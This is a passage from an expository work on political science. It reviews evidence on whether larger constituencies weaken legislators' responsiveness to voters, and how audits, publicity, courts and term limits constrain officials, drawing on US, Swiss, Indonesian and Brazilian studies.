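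Despite these losses, a larger municipality may be able to do more. Larsen (2002) cites the argument in Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte's *Size and Democracy* (1973) that citizens trade influence over their government for one that can do more. A resident of a small village may know every councillor, but gains little from it if the village cannot afford a school. After a merger, that resident has less influence over the council, but the council decides on more matters.

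Blom-Hansen and colleagues observed in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Effectiveness* (2021) that researchers knew almost nothing about whether the larger councils served people better, because most studies had measured what municipalities spent and not how well their services worked.

### Comparisons across countries

Gerring and Veenendaal (2020), in *Population and Politics*, widened the comparison to whole countries as well as regions and municipalities. They combined statistics on more than ten political outcomes with fieldwork in states of under a million people. Jugl (2021), reviewing the book, reports that Gerring and Veenendaal expected population to have the strongest effects at small sizes and therefore used its logarithm, so that going from 10,000 people to 100,000 counts as much as going from 1 million to 10 million.

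If a representative can hold 6,000 meetings a year, the first of these steps cuts the share of people they can meet from 60 per cent to 6 per cent, and the second cuts it from 0.6 per cent to 0.06 per cent. If trust fell by the same amount at each step, the loss of personal contact could explain the first fall but hardly the second.

Gerring and Veenendaal also used instrumental variables to reduce the risk that politics was influencing population rather than the reverse. This method relies on a factor that affects population and affects politics only through population. It cannot separate factors that change together as a country grows, such as diversity, distance from the capital and the number of people per legislator. In their chapter *Cohesion*, they treat heterogeneity and trust as part of the effect of scale.

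They conclude that bonds between citizens and representatives loosen as a community grows, and that formal rules and specialised organisations take over some of the role of personal acquaintance. They found no clear effect of size on the quality of public services. This fits poorly with the idea that looser bonds lead to more drift, because nearly everyone wants clean water and working schools. But good services also depend on a government's capacity, and a large country could gain enough capacity to hide some loss of control.

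## Do legislators' votes follow constituents less in larger districts?

A legislator can lose touch with a growing district and still vote the way most of its residents want. Votes therefore measure drift from residents' wishes more directly than contact or trust does, if researchers also know what those wishes were.

### Why a steeper slope can mean worse representation

Researchers rarely know what the constituents in each district want. Many have instead used regression to relate legislators' votes to district traits such as income or the presidential vote, and treated the slope as a measure of representation. *Representation in Congress* (Clinton 2006) combined answers from 100,814 survey respondents, about 230 for each US House seat, and compared them with members' votes in 1999 and 2000. Members did not fully follow the average voter in their district. Republicans, who held the majority,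 were especially responsive to constituents of their own party.

Even with good opinion data, the slope relating legislators' votes to constituents' support can be misleading. Suppose 20 per cent of residents favour a law in one small district and 80 per cent in another, while in two large districts the figures are 30 and 40 per cent. In each pair, the legislator from the district with less support votes no and the other votes yes. The slope is the change in the vote, from 0 to 1, divided by the difference in support, so it is six times as steep for the large districts.

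| | Support in the two districts | Slope | Votes that match the district majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small districts | 20% and 80% | 1.7 | 2 of 2 |
| Large districts | 30% and 40% | 10 | 1 of 2 |

Judging by the slope of votes against district opinion, legislators from large districts follow opinion six times as closely as those from small districts, even though one of them voted against the district. Constituency size could easily cause a misleading result like this. Large districts take in many different neighbourhoods, so they tend to differ less from one another than small districts do. A small difference in support can then separate the yes votes from the no votes, which makes the slope steeper.

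Matsusaka found similar reversals in real votes. In 2003 every California senator who voted on a health insurance law voted with the district majority, but the slope was steeper for a 1999 insurance law on which only 39 per cent of the state's senators did so.

Other researchers place legislators and voters on a single scale from liberal to conservative and measure the distance between them. A voter with strongly liberal views on half the issues and strongly conservative views on the rest looks like a centrist on this scale. A moderate legislator would seem very close to this voter even though they disagree on every issue.

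### Votes on thirty-three laws

Matsusaka's referendum data avoid both problems because legislators and voters voted on the same text. The 33 laws covered subjects from same-sex marriage to the name of a North Dakota university's sports teams, and voters upheld 18 of them. He classed each legislator as progressive or conservative by a score based on past votes, and each law by which party's legislators tended to support it. He could then tell whether a legislator's ideology matched the district majority's position on that law.

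| Votes included | Share congruent with the district majority |
|---|---|
| All 4,192 votes | 66.3% |
| Legislator's ideology matched district opinion | 92.9% |
| Legislator's ideology did not match | 27.9% |
| Lower chambers | 66.3% |
| Upper chambers | 66.4% |
| Laws that voters upheld | 79.6% |
| Laws that voters repealed | 48.8% |

Legislators followed their ideology 72 per cent of the time when it conflicted with district opinion. The overall figure of 66 per cent is that high because ideology and district opinion agreed in roughly six votes out of ten.

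Most of the conflicts arose when a district departed from its general leaning on a particular law, for instance when a Republican district favoured a higher minimum wage and its Republican legislator did not. Fewer arose because a district had elected someone of the opposite leaning. Legislators shared their district's general leaning, as shown by its last presidential vote, in 88 per cent of cases.

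District opinion still affected votes. A typical legislator ideologically opposed to a law had a 20 per cent chance of voting for it if 40 per cent of the district supported it, and a 50 per cent chance if 60 per cent did. With the same district support, a legislator ideologically in favour of the law was about 50 percentage points more likely to vote for it than one opposed.

One weakness is that the ideology scores come from legislators' votes, so a legislator who had spent years voting to please the district would look like one who agreed with it. Matsusaka got similar results when he used party instead of the scores, and when he compared votes by the same legislator on different laws. In the second comparison, a match between ideology and district opinion raised the chance of a congruent vote by 64 percentage points. These results make it unlikely that the finding is an artifact of the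 scores, but they do not separate a legislator's convictions from party pressure, a difficulty that Stadelmann and Torrens also faced in Switzerland.

Constituency size might also matter if legislators with many constituents misjudge what those constituents want. Such mistakes should be rare when a district is heavily on one side. But even in districts with majorities above 70 per cent, legislators whose ideology conflicted with the majority's position voted with the district only 24 per cent of the time. In Alaska, voters banned hunting wolves from aircraft. Legislators could look up how their districts had voted on the ban, but less than four years later, in 2000, the legislature overrode it by 14 votes to 5 in the Senate and 27 to 11 in the House. In the referendum that followed, 29 of the 40 House districts rejected the new law.

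### Lower and upper chambers

The comparison of chambers is relevant to constituency size because every state in the data has fewer seats in its upper chamber, so each member there represents more people. Thornton and Ulrich (1999), in *Constituency Size and Government Spending*, report that lower-chamber members in 49 states represent about 47,000 residents on average and upper-chamber members about 124,000. With the earlier time budget of 6,000 private meetings a year, the average lower-chamber member could meet 13 per cent of constituents and the average upper-chamber member 5 per cent.

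Upper chambers were about as congruent as lower chambers, both on the laws that voters upheld (80.8 per cent in upper chambers and 79.1 in lower) and on those they repealed (48.4 and 49.0). This suggests that this loss of contact did not lead to much more drift. Differences between states cannot explain the result, because both chambers voted on the same laws in the same states.

Other differences between the chambers could have hidden an effect of district size. Senators may be more experienced than lower-chamber members or receive more press coverage, which would make up for weaker contact with constituents. Their longer terms, in six of the ten states, are a less likely explanation. If longer terms loosen voters' control, they should have made senators look less responsive.

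In several states the two chambers also share districts. In Washington, the same voters in each district elect one senator and two House members. North Dakota has much the same system, as do most districts in South Dakota and Maryland. These four states passed 16 of the 33 laws. They have fewer residents per House member than per senator, but most of their House members don't face a smaller electorate than senators do. The comparison is therefore a weak test of whether legislators depart from voters' wishes because each voter has little chance of deciding an election.

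Another problem is that the data include only laws that a majority in both chambers passed, because only those can reach a referendum. Suppose 60 per cent of each chamber votes for a law that every district opposes. Congruence is then 40 per cent in both chambers, whatever the size of their constituencies. If a state senate blocked a popular bill that the lower chamber had passed, the senators' votes against it would not appear in the data.

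Opponents also had to dislike a law enough to collect signatures against it. Matsusaka therefore thinks 66 per cent congruence is probably the minimum for all laws, and suggests that the 80 per cent on upheld laws is closer to normal. Giger, Klüver and Witko studied more than 3,000 votes by 818 legislators on 27 referendums in *Electoral Vulnerability, Party Affiliation, and Dyadic Constituency Responsiveness in U.S. Legislatures*. They also found high congruence, which Matsusaka reports as 79 per cent. This kind of selection matters less when comparing groups of legislators than when estimating overall congruence, unless it pushes both groups towards the same result, as it does with the two chambers.

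The comparison is also imprecise. Congruence was 5.2 points higher on laws from 2011 onwards than on earlier ones, but Matsusaka could not distinguish that gap from chance. The chamber comparison uses the same 33 laws, so it could probably miss a gap of similar size. The chamber comparison is evidence against a large effect from doubling or tripling a constituency that already has tens of thousands of residents. A model of free-riding could also predict no large effect at that size, because in the volunteer's dilemma most of the increase in drift comes from adding the first few principals.

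### Does fear of defeat change votes?

Voters in a large electorate have little reason to monitor a legislator, and this should matter most if legislators vote with their districts out of fear of losing the next election. Matsusaka looked for signs of that fear in three places, and found only small or unstable effects:

- **Close elections.** In his simpler regression, a legislator who had won by 40 points was less than 1 point less likely to cast a congruent vote than one who had barely won. When he compared votes by the same legislator, the estimate was larger but still under 4 points.
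- **Final terms.** Legislators whom term limits barred from running again were 1.4 or 2.8 points less congruent, depending on the regression. He could not distinguish either figure from zero.
- **Media attention.** Congruence was 17 points higher on laws that made the front page of the state's leading newspaper than on laws it did not cover. When he compared votes by the same legislator, the difference fell to under 5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

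Giger and her co-authors found slightly more support for the idea that close elections matter, since Democrats, but not Republicans, were more responsive after a close election.

A small effect of close elections is hard to interpret, because a legislator may win easily by voting as the district wants. Winners in evenly divided districts are also more likely than those in one-sided districts to disagree with the majority on any given law. Without adjusting for ideology, Matsusaka found congruence of 60 per cent in districts where the last election was within 10 points and 68 per cent in the rest.

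Constituency size could therefore affect drift in another way. If a larger district contains more varied neighbourhoods and so divides more evenly, it may more often have a legislator who disagrees with its majority. Congruence would then fall with size even if voters monitored their legislators just as closely. But a larger district need not be more evenly divided, since adding a strongly Democratic suburb to a marginal district would make it more one-sided.

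### Swiss legislators who change chamber

*Quantifying parliamentary representation of constituents' preferences with quasi-experimental data* (Stadelmann, Portmann and Eichenberger, 2013) matched Swiss legislators' votes on 118 proposals from 1996 to 2009 with referendum results in their constituencies. Legislators were only slightly more likely to accept a proposal if their constituency accepted it.

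Swiss cantons elect most members of the lower chamber by proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes, but they elect members of the upper chamber mostly by majority rule. In *Incentives dominate selection*, Portmann, Stadelmann and Eichenberger (2022) followed politicians who moved from the lower chamber to the upper one and compared their parliamentary votes with referendum results. They concluded that electoral rules and voters' preferences mattered more than the kind of person voters had selected.

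Matsusaka reached almost the opposite conclusion, partly because he studied a different kind of incentive. The legislators he studied all had to win their own district, though some faced more competition than others. A Swiss politician who moves from the lower chamber to the upper needs support from a different group of voters. In a canton with nine lower-chamber seats, a party can be sure of one with just over a tenth of the vote, so its member can succeed by pleasing a minority. Winning an upper-chamber seat usually takes support from most of the canton's voters.

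The Swiss study is also better at separating incentives from ideology. A politician's convictions might change with age, but probably not at the moment of moving to another chamber. Matsusaka's ideology scores, by contrast, could include years of adaptation to a district. But the Swiss politicians who move to the upper chamber have to appeal to a broad electorate to win there, so they may be more willing than their former colleagues to adjust their votes.

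Both conclusions can be right, because ideology may explain most of the differences between legislators while incentives explain why the same legislator votes differently under new rules.

More recent Swiss evidence also points to the importance of ideology. *The (Ir-)Relevance of Demographic Characteristics for Substantive Representation* (Kläy, Portmann and colleagues, 2026) matched 54,792 decisions by 927 legislators with surveys taken after 270 popular votes. Legislators voted more closely with people who shared their political orientation, but no more closely with people of their own sex, age group, education, income or place of residence. Women held far fewer seats than men, yet legislators agreed with the majority of female voters only 2.6 points less often than with the majority of male voters. This supports the view that voters get legislators who agree with them mainly by choosing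 people with similar politics. It does not directly test whether the same legislator would vote differently under another electoral rule.

### Seats per district and residents per seat

A Swiss politician who changes chambers usually still represents the voters of the same canton, but the district magnitude (the number of seats those voters fill together) changes.

Portmann, Stadelmann and Eichenberger (2012), in *District magnitude and representation of the majority's preferences*, found that in Swiss votes from 1996 to 2008, representatives from districts with few seats voted more often with the majority of their constituents. This is probably again because a candidate in a district with many seats can win with the support of a small minority.

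Switzerland allots lower-chamber seats to cantons in proportion to their population. A canton with 900,000 residents and 20 seats would have 20 times the district magnitude (number of seats) of a canton with 45,000 residents and one seat, but both would have 45,000 residents per representative. More drift in the larger canton would therefore not show that drift grows with constituency size, which is usually defined as residents per representative.

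The total number of voters might still matter, since the second canton has 20 times as many, but a published comment on the study makes this less likely. Hix (2012), in *District magnitude and representation of the majority's preferences*, reanalysed the data without assuming that drift rises steadily with the number of seats. Members from districts with a few seats departed from the majority less than those from districts with one seat or many. If the number of voters were the main cause, members from single-seat cantons should have departed least, because those cantons are the smallest. However, only a handful of Swiss cantons have one seat, so a few unusual politicians could affect their average.

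Switzerland's upper chamber would allow a better test of constituency size. Zurich has about 40 times as many residents as Uri, yet each elects two members. Comparing members from large and small cantons would keep the number of seats constant, while the number of residents would vary far more than it does between the two chambers of an American state. The comparison would still have to account for other differences between cantons, such as Zurich being urban and diverse while Uri is rural and mountainous.

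### Direct tests of constituency size

In a 2010 book on the U.S. House of Representatives, Frederick directly tested how constituency size affects policy responsiveness, electoral competition, and constituents' contact with and approval of their representatives. The House has kept 435 seats for almost a century while the population has more than tripled, and Frederick argued that it should have more seats.

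However, as the slopes above show, members from larger districts could respond less to differences in opinion and still be closer to their own voters than members from smaller ones. House districts also differ too little in size to show what happened as the average district grew from roughly 200,000 residents in the 1910s to more than 700,000 today. The same limitation applies to his results on contact and approval.

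Direct evidence is therefore scarce. Bowen observed in 2022 that scholars had generally not treated constituency size as a main cause of how well legislatures represent people, and his own study measured opinions of government, not legislators' votes. Of the referendum results above, only the comparison of American chambers involves different numbers of residents per representative, and the chambers also differ in other ways. The evidence does not show that legislators' votes drift further from constituents' wishes as constituencies grow, but it does not rule out a moderate effect.

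### Public spending as a substitute for votes

Thornton and Ulrich looked for the effect of constituency size in state budgets. They argued that people in larger constituencies are less likely to know their legislator or the legislator's voting record, and have to spend more effort to find out. Larger constituencies also contain more conflicting interests, which makes it easier for a legislator to trade away a vote that some constituents care about. They expected both effects to let legislators spend more than voters want.

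In data from 1987 to 1991, states with larger constituencies spent more per resident. An additional 10,000 residents per state senator was associated with about $38 more spending per resident, compared with average spending of $1,975 per resident. The estimate for the lower chamber was also positive but was not statistically significant.

Thornton and Ulrich suggested that this could help explain why governments grow, since populations rise while most legislatures keep the same number of seats. Their estimates do not support this in an average state, because they also found that states with more people spend less per resident, other things equal. In a state with 40 senators and 112 lower-chamber members, another million residents would raise predicted spending by about $119 per resident through larger constituencies and lower it by $144 through the separate effect of population, a net fall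 of about $25.

Their argument also depends on the assumption, which they take from earlier research, that voters prefer a smaller government than legislators do. Where voters want better roads and schools, higher spending could mean less drift. They also mention a study of US senators in which smaller constituencies received more federal spending, the opposite of their own result. They attribute this to the Senate's equal representation of states, and argue that small states get more because their senators serve them better. They therefore treat both low state spending and high federal spending as signs of good representation.

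Spending can also rise when every legislator does what the district wants. Suppose a road costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to the district that gets it, while all districts share the cost equally. With two districts, the residents pay $5 million for a road worth $3 million, so they don't want it. With ten districts, they pay only $1 million, so they want it. If all ten districts get a road, each ends up paying $10 million for $3 million in benefits.

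In 1981 Barry Weingast and his co-authors called this the law of 1/n, where n is the number of districts. Every legislator in the example follows the district's wishes, but the legislature as a whole spends $70 million more than the roads are worth. More districts mean fewer residents in each, so this theory predicts that smaller constituencies lead to more spending, whereas Thornton and Ulrich predict that they lead to less.

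The evidence is just as divided. Chen and Malhotra (2007), in *The Law of k/n*, cite a study of US states from 1960 to 1990 in which one more state senate seat was associated with about $10 more spending per resident. Thornton and Ulrich's estimates imply that one more senator in an average state would reduce spending by about $8 per resident. In studies of single-chamber legislatures, more seats were consistently associated with more spending, but adding seats to the lower chamber of a US state legislature either had no clear effect or reduced spending.

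Chen and Malhotra attributed this pattern to the way districts overlap. In most states, each senate district contains several lower-chamber districts. If legislators can direct a project to a senate district but not to part of it, the lower-chamber members there share the benefits, so each gains less from pushing for the project when there are more of them. Spending should therefore rise with the number of senators, n, and fall with the number of lower-chamber members per senator, k. State budgets from 1964 to 2004 fitted both predictions.

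The result for k depends on the kind of project. Chen and Malhotra assumed that one resident's use of a project leaves less for others, as with a library's computers. They note that if everyone could enjoy a project in full, and legislators cared about the benefit to the average constituent, more seats in either chamber would raise spending. They based their assumption about where legislators can direct projects on interviews with the offices of only 26 lower-chamber members in Iowa and Missouri.

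If they are right, constituency size has no single effect on spending. Adding members to either chamber shrinks that chamber's constituencies, but a state spends more when it adds senators and less when it adds lower-chamber members. In either case, no legislator has to depart further from what their constituents want.

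## What audits, publicity and the threat of removal change

Most of the legislators in these comparisons faced similar scrutiny and similar threats of removal, so the differences among them show little about the effects of either. Other researchers have deliberately changed the scrutiny or the threat, or found places where a government did so. Several measured how much money went missing, an amount that nearly all principals agree should be zero.

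### Inspections and complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for the US Congress to monitor government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020), this means reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies, then waits for complaints.

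The principals pay for inspections whether or not anything is wrong. The cost depends mainly on how much the agent does, and a legislator casts no more votes for 700,000 constituents than for 50,000. An office that keeps a file on each resident has more work in a larger population, but inspectors can check a sample. If 1 file in 100 contains a certain fault, a random check of 300 files has a 95 per cent chance of finding it, whether the office holds 10,000 files or 10 million.

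Inspectors miss whatever they do not look for, and samples miss rare faults. If a fault affects only 1 file in 100,000, a random check of 300 files has a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. Complaints are better at revealing rare faults when there are many files. Among 10 million files, the fault affects 100 people, and if each has a 5 per cent chance of complaining, at least one almost certainly will. Among a million files it affects only 10 people, and the chance of at least one complaint is 40 per cent. A rare fault can therefore be easier to discover in a larger population.

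Unlike people in the volunteer's dilemma, those who want their own money back don't wait for a neighbour to complain. But people who each lose very little, like the consumers who pay for the clothing tariff, have little reason to complain, and nobody can complain about harm they don't notice.

Complaints require little effort from Congress until it has to act on them. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that individual legislators must sometimes intervene for a system based on complaints to work, and each may prefer to leave that to a colleague. Yet Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found in an exploratory analysis that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

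### One audit for 2,500 people

An audit costs the same however many people rely on it. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied audits of village road projects in Indonesia that cost $335 each. The average village had about 2,500 adults, so an audit cost 13 cents per adult. Olken estimated that it brought a village about $1,213, or 49 cents per adult, mostly by making the road last longer.

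No villager would have paid for the audit alone. It cost about as much as a typical person in the area spent in 22 months, and would have gained the buyer 49 cents. The price was therefore in the range where nobody audits, as in the model of two committees.

In a district of a million people, the same audit would cost each person a thirtieth of a cent. As with the flat owners' levy, everybody has to pay, which usually requires a government with the power to tax. Olken added $134 per audit for the economic damage done by raising the money through taxes and $31 for the time villagers spent at extra meetings, which brings the total to $500, or 20 cents per adult.

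News reporting also costs less per person in a larger group. A reporter who costs $60,000 a year costs $30 per household in a town of 2,000 households and 30 cents in a city of 200,000. The town may have no reporter. A larger group can therefore end up better informed about its agent, even though each member has less reason to investigate.

### Roads in Java

In 2003, 608 villages in East and Central Java were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800 for its project, more than the village's usual annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and explained its spending at public meetings.

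The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 per cent of these projects. Olken randomly selected subdistricts where the agency would check every project in the study, and villages there learned this before construction began. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. In a separate experiment, he randomly selected villages where his team handed out 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting about spending. Some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms, and the team read out a summary of the replies.

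To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Some sand always blows away or escapes measurement, so the team built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears when nobody steals any. The missing money was the difference between what a village said it had spent and the engineers' estimate of what the road had cost.

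| Treatment and type of spending | Missing without the treatment | Missing with it |
|---|---|---|
| Certain audit, whole road | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations, whole road | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations, materials only | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| Invitations, unskilled wages only | 36.9% | 18.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms, whole road | 25.2% | 22.8% |

Making audits certain reduced missing spending by 8.5 percentage points, or about 30 per cent. In one version of the analysis, the fall was only 4.8 points, which Olken could not distinguish from chance. When he included the culverts and walls that villages built alongside the road, the fall was about 9 points in every version. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors demanded, because the effect was much the same whether auditors visited during construction or only after the engineers had finished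 measuring.

In the baseline formula d = g/(p·k), raising the chance of detection from 4 to 100 per cent would cut drift by 96 per cent. Drift actually fell by 30 per cent, which in the formula corresponds to a 44 per cent rise in p·k. One reason for the gap is that audits do not always detect theft. Auditors reported some problem in 90 per cent of villages, but mostly poor paperwork, such as a missing receipt, which suggests theft without proving it. Another reason is that villages without an audit still had project engineers, public meetings and a complaints office, so the chance of detection was never as low as 4 per cent.

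The sanctions were also weak, because prosecutors rarely charged village officials. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, audits brought missing spending down to about 6 per cent. Audits seem to achieve more when the agent risks a real loss, such as losing office.

### Why villagers guarded the wages

The invitations raised attendance at the meetings by about 40 per cent, and nearly all the newcomers were villagers without any official position. Yet overall missing spending hardly fell. Villagers discussed possible corruption at only 7 per cent of meetings, and the invitations raised that share by less than 3 percentage points.

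The exception was wages, where the missing share fell by half. Officials often stole wages by persuading people to work for free and then billing the project for their labour. A worker who exposed this could hope to get the money, whereas exposing a theft of gravel would only make the road a little better for everyone, so each villager had a reason to leave it to others.

Olken found two signs that the invitations' effect on wage theft was not mainly due to workers noticing missing wages more easily than missing rocks. Villagers' suspicions about corruption matched overpricing of materials but bore almost no relation to how much wage money was missing, so villagers do not seem to have known more about wages. The invitations also reduced wage theft less where more of the workers came from other villages and could not attend the meetings. He treats this second result as speculative, because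 villages that hired outsiders may have differed in other ways.

Officials could also influence who did the monitoring. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 points, depending on the method, when schoolchildren took the comment forms home, though not every estimate was statistically significant. It did not fall in villages where neighbourhood heads handed out the forms. Replies in those villages were more favourable, which suggests that the heads had chosen people likely to approve.

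Olken concluded that ordinary citizens can monitor private benefits such as subsidised food or medical care, where each person knows what they should have received and wants it. Professional auditors are better suited to roads. But both treatments took place only once, and he warned that auditors who return to the same villages for years may begin to take bribes.

### Mayors and the lottery

Brazil's audits show what happens when voters learn the results. In 2003 the federal government began to choose municipalities by public lottery and check how they had spent federal money. Between 10 and 15 auditors spent about ten days in each place inspecting accounts and building works and listening to residents' complaints. The government then posted a summary online and sent it to the media.

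In one town, the auditors found that the mayor's office had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. The contractor had given the mayor's family an apartment.

Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could stand for re-election in 2004. Some were audited before the election and others after. Because the lottery decided the timing, the second group shows how mayors with similar records fared when voters had not seen an audit report.

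On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chance of re-election, but audits helped some mayors and hurt others. If the report listed two violations involving corruption, the chance fell by 7 percentage points, and with three it fell by almost 14. Where there was a local radio station, two violations lowered the chance by 11 points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Ferraz and Finan infer that voters had expected some corruption and punished only mayors who were more corrupt than expected.

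Municipalities with a radio station might have differed in other ways, such as having richer or better-educated residents. The results held when Ferraz and Finan allowed for many such differences, but only the timing of the audits was random.

Free-riding did little to stop the auditors' findings from spreading, because some people, such as rival candidates, had far more to gain from exposing a mayor than an ordinary voter did. In the small city of Viçosa, the challenger showed the findings on a large screen in the city centre and beat the mayor by 200 votes.

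### Fear of the courts

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, asked whether the audits also changed how mayors behaved later. By February 2015 the government had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, auditing some more than once. They compared municipalities facing a repeat audit with those facing their first. Since the lottery chose both groups, any difference should be due to the earlier audit.

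Corruption was 8 per cent lower in municipalities that had been audited before. Mayors also seem to have learned from their neighbours' audits when they heard about them. An additional audit in a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5 per cent in places with local media. Counting these wider effects, Avis and colleagues estimate that the audits saved about R$567,000 a year per municipality, around an eighth of the money officials would otherwise have diverted.

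An earlier audit also raised the chance of legal action by 20 per cent. The study fitted a mathematical model of mayors' and voters' choices to the data to separate the effect of the courts from the effect of elections. The model attributes 72 per cent of the fall in corruption to mayors' fear of legal costs, and less to fear of defeat or to voters choosing better mayors. The exact share depends on the model, but the courts plausibly played an important part. Brazilian courts convicted fewer than 50 mayors of misconduct in 2004 and more than 400 in 2009, and a conviction barred a mayor from office for at least five years.

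A prosecutor's power does not shrink as the electorate grows. A single court can convict the mayor of a village or a large city, whereas voters can remove a mayor only if enough of them change their votes.

In the study's simulations, raising legal costs by 10 per cent reduced corruption by about 9.8 per cent. Raising the chance of an audit by 10 per cent reduced it by 14.6 per cent among first-term mayors and 9.3 per cent among second-term mayors, who could not stand again. The baseline formula gives a 9.1 per cent fall for a 10 per cent rise in either p or k. First-term mayors may respond more because an audit also threatens their re-election.

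Avis and colleagues describe an experiment by Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig in which the government told 120 Brazilian municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and cut the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20 per cent. In Indonesia, audits that were certain to happen reduced missing money by 30 per cent. The two studies measured different things in different countries, but they make it plausible that a moderate risk of an audit brings much of the benefit of a certain one at a fraction of the cost.

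Audits are less effective when politicians can predict them. In Puerto Rico, Gustavo Bobonis and his co-authors found that reports published just before an election reduced corruption for a short time, but the improvement faded in later rounds. Brazilian mayors, by contrast, could not predict whether the lottery would pick them or how many lotteries the government would hold during their term.

### When information changes little

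Campaigns that only inform voters have had less success. In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, Thad Dunning and co-authors (2019) coordinated randomised trials in several countries in which researchers told voters how their politicians had performed, and found no evidence overall that the information changed how people voted. They analysed good and bad news separately, so the result is not explained by opposite effects, like those in Brazil, cancelling out.

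Free-riding explains why voters don't look for such information, but it's a weaker explanation for why they ignore information delivered to their door, since using it takes almost no effort once they have decided to vote. They may care more about a candidate's party than about a report on the candidate's record, or they may already know what the report contains.

They may also doubt that anyone else has seen it. Olken's comment forms made meetings more likely to take serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, though meetings rarely did so in any village. With the forms, villagers raised suspected corruption no more often than with invitations alone, but Olken suggests they became more willing to side with a critic once they knew many others agreed. A radio broadcast can have this effect across a whole town, since listeners know their neighbours have heard it too.

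Auditors and courts can act without voters. Their staff are paid even if no citizen reads the report, and a mayor who fears prison has reason to behave even if every voter is loyal. This probably explains much of the difference between the effects of central audits and voter information, though no experiment has compared the two in the same place with the same sanctions.

### Press coverage

James Snyder and David Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, used the accidental fit between newspaper markets and US congressional districts. A newspaper has more reason to cover a representative when nearly all its readers live in that representative's district than when they are scattered over many districts.

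Where the fit was poor, newspapers wrote less about the representative, and fewer constituents could recall his or her name. Representatives with less coverage also did less for their districts. They appeared less often as witnesses before committees and were less likely to vote against their party, and their districts received less federal money.

How well a district matches a newspaper's market depends on where the boundaries run, so the match can get better or worse as the district grows. Residents of a city of 700,000 with its own newspaper may know more about their representative than residents of a rural district of 100,000 who read a paper from the next state.

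Monitoring can weaken without any change in the number of principals. Ferraz and Finan cite Matthew Gentzkow's study of the arrival of television in the United States. After it arrived, people read fewer newspapers, listened to less radio and knew less about politics, and fewer of them voted.

Better-informed groups may also gain at others' expense. Ferraz and Finan cite Strömberg's finding that US counties with more radio listeners received more New Deal relief money. If total relief spending was fixed, the extra money came from other counties, and politicians may have moved further from what the public as a whole preferred.

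### After the last election

Voters can no longer remove a legislator whom term limits bar from running again. In *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, Fouirnaies and Hall (2022) followed US state legislators into such terms and found that they sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. But they found little evidence that the legislators systematically moved to the left or right in the votes they cast.

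This fits Matsusaka's small and uncertain estimates for final terms. Almost every legislator gains from working less, so effort falls when the threat of defeat disappears, but a legislator who shares the voters' views gains nothing by voting differently. Disagreement among voters also matters. They agree that their legislator should turn up but not on how to vote, so a threat from voters as a whole pushes more consistently towards attendance than towards any policy.

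Governors and mayors have more to gain than legislators because they control budgets. Avis and colleagues cite research that found Brazilian mayors in their final term were much more corrupt than those who could stand again. They also cite a study of US governors by Boragan Aruoba, Allan Drazen and Razvan Vlaicu, who estimated that the chance of re-election raised the share making a high effort in their first term by 13 percentage points. Their study measured effort by voters' approval, which can also change for reasons outside a governor's control.

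State legislators in their last permitted term still face some sanctions. Many go on to seek another office or a job in lobbying, so they have a reputation to protect. Their effort might fall by more if they had no such prospects.

### Votes that constituents rarely see

Votes in US House committees provide another test, because the public has difficulty finding them. If legislators followed their districts' wishes mainly because voters were watching, they should feel freer to depart from those wishes in committee than on the floor.

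Ryan's *The Quality of District Representation in U.S. House Committees* uses committee votes from 1995 to 2016 to rank the members of each committee from liberal to conservative. The rankings mostly followed the partisanship of the members' districts. Members from the most Democratic districts were about 2.7 standard deviations more liberal than those from the most Republican ones. Members' positions in committee also resembled their positions in floor votes. Like other studies of slopes, this one does not show how far any member's position was from the district's.

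Ryan found no sign that individual members adjusted their votes as their districts changed, either over time or when new boundaries gave them different constituents. Districts got the committee votes they wanted because they had chosen suitable people, which supports the argument that a like-minded legislator needs little watching. It also means that the gap between a member's votes and the district's wishes can grow if the district changes while the same person keeps the seat.

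The connection between votes and districts disappeared on committees that had both a lopsided majority and a large staff. Ryan takes lopsided majorities as a sign that a party has strong views on the committee's subject, and large staffs as a sign that the subject is complex. On such committees, members may follow their party or their own expertise. But these measures are indirect, and the difference between committees with the smallest and largest majorities was not quite statistically significant.

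Fear of defeat seems to matter a little even here. The link between district and voting record was about a third weaker for members who had run unopposed than for those who had barely won. A member in a close race may worry that an opponent will find an old committee vote and advertise it. This would be another case of a rival monitoring on the voters' behalf.

### When monitoring does harm

Monitoring one kind of drift can increase another. Olken's auditors checked receipts and inspected roads but did not ask who got the jobs. In the villages they audited, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. The average likelihood for all households was 30 per cent.

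Officials seem to have hired relatives as favours, though relatives may have been more reliable workers. People with many other social ties in the village, whom the project head could presumably also trust, did not gain jobs in the same way, and officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled work. If officials were replacing theft with favours, the fall in missing money overstates the benefit of the audits. Suppose a project head steals $1,000 in materials and gives relatives $200 in unearned wages. An audit cuts the theft to $600, but the favours rise to $400. Measured losses fall by 40 per cent, but total losses fall by only 17 per cent.

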